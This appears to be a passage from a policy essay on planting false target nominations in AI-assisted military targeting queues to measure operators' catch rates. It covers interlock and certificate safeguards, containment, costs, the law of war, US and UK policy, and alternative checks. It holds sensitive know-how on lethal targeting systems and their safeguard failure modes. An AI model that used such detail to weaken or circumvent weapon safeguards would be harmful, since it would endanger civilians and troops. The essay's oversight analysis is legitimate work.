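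The simplest interlock blocks every nomination that has a tag, but a planted nomination that loses its tag can still reach the weapon. A fail-safe interlock also blocks any nomination it cannot verify as real. The software that handles live sensor data could give each real nomination a digital signature that no other program can produce. The weapon link would then pass only nominations that had this signature and no tag.

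| Fault | Link that only blocks tags | Link that also requires a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A plant loses its tag | The plant passes | Blocked |
| A plant wrongly gets a certificate | Does not arise | Blocked by its tag |
| A real nomination loses its certificate | Does not arise | Blocked until someone checks |
| A real nomination wrongly gets a tag | Blocked | Blocked until someone checks |

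With the second design, no single fault lets a plant through. In the earlier example of a force of 500, operators receive 8,000 plants a month. If they catch 80 percent, they approve the other 1,600, and only the interlock keeps those from reaching a weapon. If one tag in 10,000 were lost, about two approved plants a year would pass the weapon link with the simple interlock. With the fail-safe interlock, lost tags alone would let none through, but if certificates were lost equally often, about 40 of the 400,000 real nominations each month would have to wait for a manual check.

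Testers could accidentally certify a false nomination as real. This would happen if the copy of the targeting software that nominated the lorry carrying pipes could issue certificates, and the nomination's tag would then be the only safeguard left. To prevent this, testers would need a copy that cannot issue certificates, running on a computer with no connection to the live system.

As a further barrier, the field that a weapon reads for coordinates could stay empty for a planted target, while the operator's screen takes the location from a separate file. But neither this nor the interlock would stop an operator from reading the coordinates to a gun crew over the radio.

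### Containing and ending a test

In 1979 the test scenario entered the system before the point where computers shared warnings with other command centres. A programme should insert plants after that point, at the operator's station, so the system doesn't copy them to other units. A filter could also block outgoing data that lacks a certificate. The control team that answers questions about plants would need a display of outgoing data, like the one NORAD added in 1980, to see whether any plants got out.

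Once the operator approves or rejects a planted nomination, the software should immediately disclose the test and remove the nomination. Airport systems similarly remove fictional weapons, and the mammography study blocked official reports. Without disclosure, colleagues might start planning a flight or moving troops after an approval, and a conscientious operator might warn other units about the machine's mistake after a rejection. However, every disclosure gives the operator feedback, which may change later decisions. If the operator defers, the test should end after a fixed time, such as the half hour after which nominations lapse in the lorry example.

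A single command should remove every plant at once. In 2001 an officer on the floor dealt with the simulated feed more than half an hour before headquarters called, which suggests that the shift leader should be able to give the command without permission. Staff then had to turn off switches at their own positions. In a planting programme, the software could remove all the plants itself, and each station could confirm the removal. If the control team's list shows three active plants but only two stations confirm, the team knows one remains.

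The same command should suspend planting in an emergency, and the screens should show that no tests are running, so that operators know everything they see comes from the live system. The software could suspend planting automatically when friendly troops come under attack or a missile warning arrives. The programme's designers should define an emergency narrowly in advance, so that they can keep testing operators in busy periods, and report how many hours of testing they lost.

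Finally, the programme has to delete its plants from intelligence records. An approved plant could remain there as a report of a missile launcher at a particular place, and accounts of the Minab strike show how long a wrong entry can stay in a database. Plants could also enter the network's training data, and the network might then learn to recognise the testers' lorry. The control team would need to keep a sealed copy for the results, outside the operational databases. To check that deletion worked, testers could give each plant an invented but plausible serial number and search every database for it a week later.

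### A plant that loses its tag

If a software fault strips the tag from the planted lorry and the operator approves it as a target, the weapon link still blocks it because it has no certificate. But if the other safeguards depend on the tag, the operator never learns that the lorry was a test, the removal command misses it, and it stays in the records as a launcher.

Those safeguards should therefore use the control team's own list, which gives each plant's number, location, station and expiry time. A timer at the operator's station could remove each plant when it expires, even if the connection to the list failed.

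Engineers can test the interlock far more easily than they can test operators. On a disconnected copy of the system, they could strip the tags from 3,000 planted nominations and try to send each one to a simulated weapon. If the interlock blocked all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate on untagged plants below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

Calculations that multiply small risks deserve more caution. Suppose one plant in 10,000 loses its tag and one in 10,000 wrongly gets a certificate. If the two faults are unrelated, both affect one plant in 100 million, and an approved plant would pass the weapon link about once in 5,000 years. But a single faulty update could cause both. If even one lost tag in 100 came with a wrong certificate, an approved plant would pass the link about once in 50 years. NORAD's experience in 1979 is a reason to expect linked faults, since its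 engineers could not reproduce the fault that let the test data in. Tests on a copy of the system only cover faults that someone has thought of.

### A real nomination with a plant's tag

The opposite mistake, tagging a real target as a plant, could kill people on the operator's own side. Suppose the machine correctly nominates a rocket launcher, but the nomination is wrongly tagged as a plant. When the operator approves it, the software displays a message saying it was a test and removes it, and the launcher then fires.

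An interlock that fails safe holds back a weapon when in doubt, but it does not prevent the software from mistaking a real nomination for a test and removing it from the screen, which is dangerous. The software should disclose a test only if the nomination matches an entry on the control team's list and has no certificate. It should apply the same rule before deleting a nomination, or the programme could destroy the only record of a real launcher. If the tag and the certificate contradict each other, the software should hold the nomination back from the weapon link but keep it on the screen while the control team checks it.

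Software that combines reports of the same object could mislabel a real target as a planted one. If a real launcher appeared close to a planted one's fictional location, the software might merge the two and give the real launcher the plant's tag. The radar computer in March 1980 made a related error when it treated a simulated target as real. A programme should keep plants out of this merging process and automatically withdraw a plant if a live sensor detects something similar nearby.

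### An operator who takes a real warning for a test

No tag can stop an operator from mistaking a real warning for a test. Repeated false warnings can also lead people to demand more evidence. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert crews at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors. This was a reasonable precaution, but it used some of the few minutes bombers would have had to escape. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, and nobody could answer from experience. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts after the 1979 incident.

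A programme can reduce the danger by never planting anything that suggests an attack is under way, so that operators would know a warning of incoming fire is never one of the programme's tests. They would need a firm rule to treat every other nomination as real until the software identifies it as planted.

Some operators would still guess which nominations were tests, as the Dutch firearms examiners did. The programme should therefore investigate every real nomination that someone dismissed as a test. Its designers could set a limit on such cases in advance and stop planting false nominations if operators exceeded it.

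## Cost, law and acceptance in live operations

Even if the safeguards keep every planted nomination away from a weapon, planting takes up operators' time and may change how they treat real targets. The added time is small. If a unit reviews 300 nominations a day and spends a minute on each, an insertion rate of 2 percent adds six planted nominations, or six minutes on top of five hours' work.

### When six minutes becomes expensive

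The change in operators' behaviour could do far more harm. In several laboratory experiments, artificial signals made people readier to respond. If 5 percent of the machine's 300 daily nominations are false, 285 are correct. If plants led operators to reject one more correct nomination in every hundred, the unit would miss about three more real targets a day. It might find some of them again later, but a rocket launcher that drives off may never be found again.

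If a colleague could recover all the wrongly rejected targets by looking again, the recoveries would take more staff time than the six minutes of labour if each took more than about two minutes. At ten minutes each, they would take almost half an hour a day, and a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the false rejection rate would match the six minutes. Staff time would not be a sensible measure of the harm if a lost launcher later fired on troops.

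In return, operators would catch a few more errors. If their false rejection rate rises from 5 to 6 percent and their sensitivity, *d′*, stays the same, their catch rate rises from 80 to about 82 percent. With 15 false nominations a day, they would catch roughly one more every three days and wrongly reject about eight more real targets for each extra catch. A commander who considers a wrongful strike more than eight times as bad as a missed target should welcome the change, although an order to be more cautious might have the same effect without any plants.

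At six false nominations a day, planting the 400 needed to measure the unit's catch rate would take 67 days. Operators would reject about 190 extra real targets in that time. If knowing that tests exist is enough to cause the extra rejections, planting only three a day would double both the time and the number of extra real targets rejected.

A programme could look for this effect by comparing months with and without planting. In the example, the share of real nominations that operators reject would rise from 8.75 to about 9.8 percent. Detecting that rise with 80 percent power would require about 11,500 real nominations in each period, which takes 38 days, or more if operators differ much from one another. A change in the machine's error rate could produce the same rise.

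The staff who run the tests cost more than the operators who take them. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Cost | Assumption | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plants | Six plants at one minute each | 6 minutes |
| Recovering rejected targets | About three at ten minutes each | 28 minutes |
| Building plants | Two hours each, with ten operators seeing each one | 72 minutes |
| Control team | One person on duty around the clock | 24 hours |

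Building the false nominations is the largest part of the work, and would take 12 hours a day if each were used only once. Testing on only a few randomly chosen shifts would reduce that time.

Operators may also ask for another look at a planted target. In the lorry example, 24 percent did so, which would mean about 43 requests a month here. If the control team failed to stop one in 20 of these requests, a drone would fly to an empty field about twice a month, leaving something real unwatched.

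Planted nominations delay the review of real ones. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the time that the operator is busy. If reviews average one minute, plants that add 2 percent to the workload lengthen the average wait from 60 to about 62 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, and from 9 to more than 11 minutes for one who is busy 90 percent of the time. Busy periods are also when commanders most need to know the catch rate, so the people running the programme would have to decide beforehand how long a queue they could tolerate.

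### Verifying targets under Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United Kingdom is a party and interprets "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, although its law-of-war manual also calls for feasible precautions.

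The legal case for measuring operators is that a commander who relies on them to verify targets should have some evidence that they can, although Article 57 doesn't mention such measurement. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that states need to test the whole arrangement in which people use targeting software, including the data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. Without such tests, they say, a state cannot establish that the software supports the verification the law requires. They do not propose planting errors, but the share of planted errors that operators catch would supply part of the evidence they want.

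They also argue that when technology makes extra precautions feasible, it can raise the standard by which an attack is judged. A bad test result might have a similar effect, though this argument doesn't appear to have been made in any published legal analysis. Suppose planted nominations show that a unit catches only 60 percent of errors, so six of the 15 false nominations get through each day. A second operator who checked every approval, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first operator's, would reduce the six to between two and three. This would take about 277 more reviews, or four and a half hours, a day. A commander who knew this would find it hard to call the second check infeasible when staff were available.

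Planting could also interfere with the duty to verify targets. That duty applies to every attack, so a good average does not excuse a careless approval. Losing six minutes in five hours to plants matters little on a normal day but more when many urgent targets are waiting. The more serious danger is that an operator mistakes a real nomination for a test and approves it without checking.

Operators who reject correct nominations more often don't breach Article 57, even if this puts their own side at risk, because the article never obliges anyone to attack.

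### Using the results in Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Whether this covers software that only nominates targets is debatable. A state could avoid the question by reviewing the software together with the weapons and procedures it supports.

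Because the review should come before a weapon enters service, the first catch rates would have to come from exercises or recorded missions. Live plants could later show whether the review's assumptions still held. Suppose lawyers approved a system assuming that operators would have four minutes per nomination and catch at least 90 percent of errors. If operators then caught 150 of 200 live plants, the exact interval would run from about 68 to 81 percent, well below the assumed 90 percent. The reviewers could demand more time per nomination, bar the system from the kinds of scene where operators did worst, or withdraw their approval.

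No treaty sets a minimum catch rate, so the measured rate cannot by itself settle whether a system is lawful. Because planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, reviewers would also need a description of the planted errors and the results for each type.

### What US and British policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. The directive also concentrates on the weapon, but much of the AI in the war with Iran was used before anyone aimed a weapon,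 so the directive is an awkward fit for software such as Maven.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also requires testing and evaluation of AI systems and says that commanders remain accountable. It orders standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate". These methods could include a catch rate, but the memorandum does not require one, and its first priority is faster adoption.

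US defense procurement might also have no required step that would use a measured catch rate. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting system through the Pentagon's procedure for buying software. It finds plenty of high-level guidance on human oversight but no mandatory planning document or review stage that puts the guidance into practice.

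British policy is more detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires staff to monitor an AI system's performance while it is in use. It recommends, but does not require, that a subject expert make additional checks of the output when the AI supports important or risky decisions. Projects must also analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews, and a catch rate would be good evidence for those reviews.

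The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years. A review of the November 2024 version was therefore due by the end of November 2026, and a newer text may have replaced it. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's scientists. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's guidance for industry treats assurance as a continuing cycle and calls for evidence about whole systems as well as models.

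None of these public policies appears to require planted errors or to forbid them. Classified orders may say more.

### Deceiving one's own operators

Even a declared blind programme misleads operators about particular nominations. Whether it needs their consent depends partly on whether it counts as research.

JSP 936 requires research involving human participants during AI development, which can include tests and other data collection, to follow the UK Ministry of Defence's separate research rules. It is less clear whether those rules cover routine checks of a system already in service. In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal regulations on human research, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It excludes authorised operational activities in support of defence missions. A unit that used planted nominations only to check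 its own standards could probably call this quality control. Randomly assigning operators to work with or without planted nominations, and publishing the comparison, looks much more like research.

An ethics committee could review the programme before it starts, even where the rules do not require it. If operators have to consent, someone outside the chain of command should ask them, because a junior soldier may not feel free to refuse a commanding officer.

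Letting operators opt out can bias the measured catch rate. Suppose 70 percent of a unit takes part and catches 85 percent of errors, while the rest would catch 65 percent. The unit's true catch rate is 79 percent, but the programme would measure 85 percent. A force that wants an unbiased figure would have to include everyone, which makes it more important to disclose the rules fully.

Failing a test may also distress operators. An operator who approves a planted nomination showing an apartment block learns moments later that people might have died if it had been real. No published study appears to have examined how operators react to such a message. Airport screeners receive similar notices when they miss an imaginary bomb, but their error is failing to stop an attack rather than authorising one. Supervisors should be ready to talk to anyone who fails, and designers have little reason to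 make planted scenes more gruesome than real nominations.

### Learning from failures without punishing bad luck

The European Union's data protection supervisor warns against blaming the operator when an automated system fails. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed the mistake. If an operator fails to catch a planted false target, the reason might be a long queue, an old satellite image or a commander who dislikes rejections.

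Two civilian cases in the document show how managers can discourage staff from checking or overriding automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Staff were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Operators whose commander counts only strikes would be under similar pressure, and retraining them would not remove it.

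Individual scores are also too noisy for routine punishment. Suppose 100 operators each truly catch 80 percent of errors and each see 20 plants. About nine of them would catch fewer than 14 through bad luck, and would be punished if 14 were the pass mark. A low score could reasonably lead to extra training or a longer test. Discipline makes more sense for operators who tamper with the programme or share details of its plants.

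After a wrongful strike, investigators would probably want to see the operator's record. They would learn little from knowing that the operator caught 14 of 20 planted errors, since the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 46 to 88 percent. The unit's results and the circumstances that day would be more informative. A force should decide who may see individual scores before it collects any, and it should not promise operators confidentiality that a court could override.

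A commander who has read that operators miss 40 percent of errors can't later claim to have assumed that the reviews worked. This could discourage commanders from measuring at all or tempt them to ask for false nominations that are easy to catch. Nobody appears to have raised this problem in print, but it is a good reason to let an independent team choose the false nominations and report the results.

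Secrecy is easier to justify for some results than for others. If an enemy learned that operators approve most inflatable launchers, it would buy more of them. An overall catch rate would reveal less, but could still help an enemy decide whether decoys were worth the money. Shoker and Dorsey want enough transparency for public scrutiny, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls for as much transparency as security allows. One compromise would be to give the full results to cleared legislators and an outside auditor, and to publish the method, the number of false nominations planted and whether the unit met its standard.

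### Who has argued for planting, and who against

No publication appears to recommend planting false targets in a live military queue. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closest, suggesting that threat image projection could keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions of any kind. It also mentions that simulated anomalies yield data on operators' attention, but it does not discuss this military use.

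Other writers support testing human oversight but do not propose planting false nominations. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies for civilian government and concluded that most evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Wood and colleagues worry that target-nominating systems let people offload the decision about who lives or dies. A low catch rate would be evidence that operators were doing this.

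Green also argues that ineffective oversight gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them shift blame to junior staff. A high catch rate on false nominations that are easy to spot could have the same effects in a targeting system, and the figure could make the oversight look scientific.

Hunter and colleagues, who limited their military drill to training, still offer the clearest published objection to live military use. Nobody has published the objections that live planting could lose real targets, lengthen queues and lead operators to mistake real nominations for tests in work on targeting. These objections are inferences from other fields, but the possible loss of three real targets a day is serious enough that supporters of live planting should have to address it.

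Politics may matter as much as any of these arguments. According to Shoker and Dorsey, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". They also report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. Its experts would have been well suited to check whether a nominated building was civilian.

### Safer ways to check operators

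Each alternative to live planting answers a slightly different question.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in exercises | What operators can catch when they expect a test | Probably overstates routine performance |
| Replay of recorded missions | Catch rate and false rejection rate on real cases with known answers | Operators may remember cases and cannot send a sensor back |
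| Parallel queue with no link to weapons | Performance on current data at the current pace | Needs extra operators, who know that nothing depends on them |
| Independent second review | Real errors that operators caught or approved | Reviewers may miss the same errors |
| Investigation after strikes | Harm from errors that got through, whatever their source | Slow, and comes after the damage |

Exercises are the easiest place to begin. JSP 936 already calls it essential for training to include unusual cases that stress human-machine teams. An exercise can also test claims about speed. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an Army exercise. They object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Planting the same errors with and without the assistant would have shown whether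 operators still caught them when using it.

Replayed missions let testers show the same case to many operators and control the proportion of errors. But recorded cases with known answers would over-represent errors that were easy to discover. If an operator asks for another sensor pass, the tester can offer only what the original crew recorded.

A parallel queue copies current nominations to a second set of operators whose decisions are not acted on. Testers can add false nominations to it without risking a strike, and they can fix the share of errors without matching the rate at which false nominations are inserted in live operations. It would be reckless to hide from operators which queue is live, even to make the work more realistic, because someone handling real nominations might assume that they didn't matter.

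**A second review** of operators' decisions uses the machine's real errors rather than planted ones, and can stop a strike if it takes place beforehand. If it takes place afterwards on a sample, the harm may already have occurred and errors outside the sample stay hidden, a weakness the EDPS identifies in all such sampling. The EDPS also distinguishes reviewers who see the first decision from those who judge independently. For measurement, the second reviewer should not see the first decision, because knowing that a colleague approved the target could encourage agreement.

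The time needed to find real errors through a second review depends on how often the machine errs. If 5 percent of nominations are false and a careful review takes ten minutes, finding 200 errors takes about 4,000 reviews, or 670 hours, even if the reviewers miss nothing. Building 200 single-use plants at two hours each takes 400 hours. At that error rate, testing operators on real errors may justify the extra 270 hours. If only 0.5 percent are false, the reviews take nearly 6,700 hours and the plants still take 400. Planting therefore saves the most time when machine errors are rare, but that is also when it most distorts the proportion of errors that operators see.

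Investigations after strikes can uncover failures that planted nominations would not, such as an outdated database or a target that people chose without the machine. But they miss the machine errors that operators rejected, so they cannot give a catch rate by themselves. If 1.1 percent of approvals are wrong, investigators would also have to examine about 900 randomly chosen strikes to find ten errors. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. That count does not show how many of the deaths an operator could have prevented.

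A force could combine replayed missions with independent review of a random sample of live decisions. If both methods gave a catch rate near 80 percent, live planting would add little. If operators caught 90 percent of errors in replay but 65 percent in the live sample, the force would first need to replay the live cases to other operators to check whether those errors were harder to catch. If those operators caught many more of the errors than the live operators had, time pressure or habit would be a likely cause, and a short trial of live plants could help identify which.
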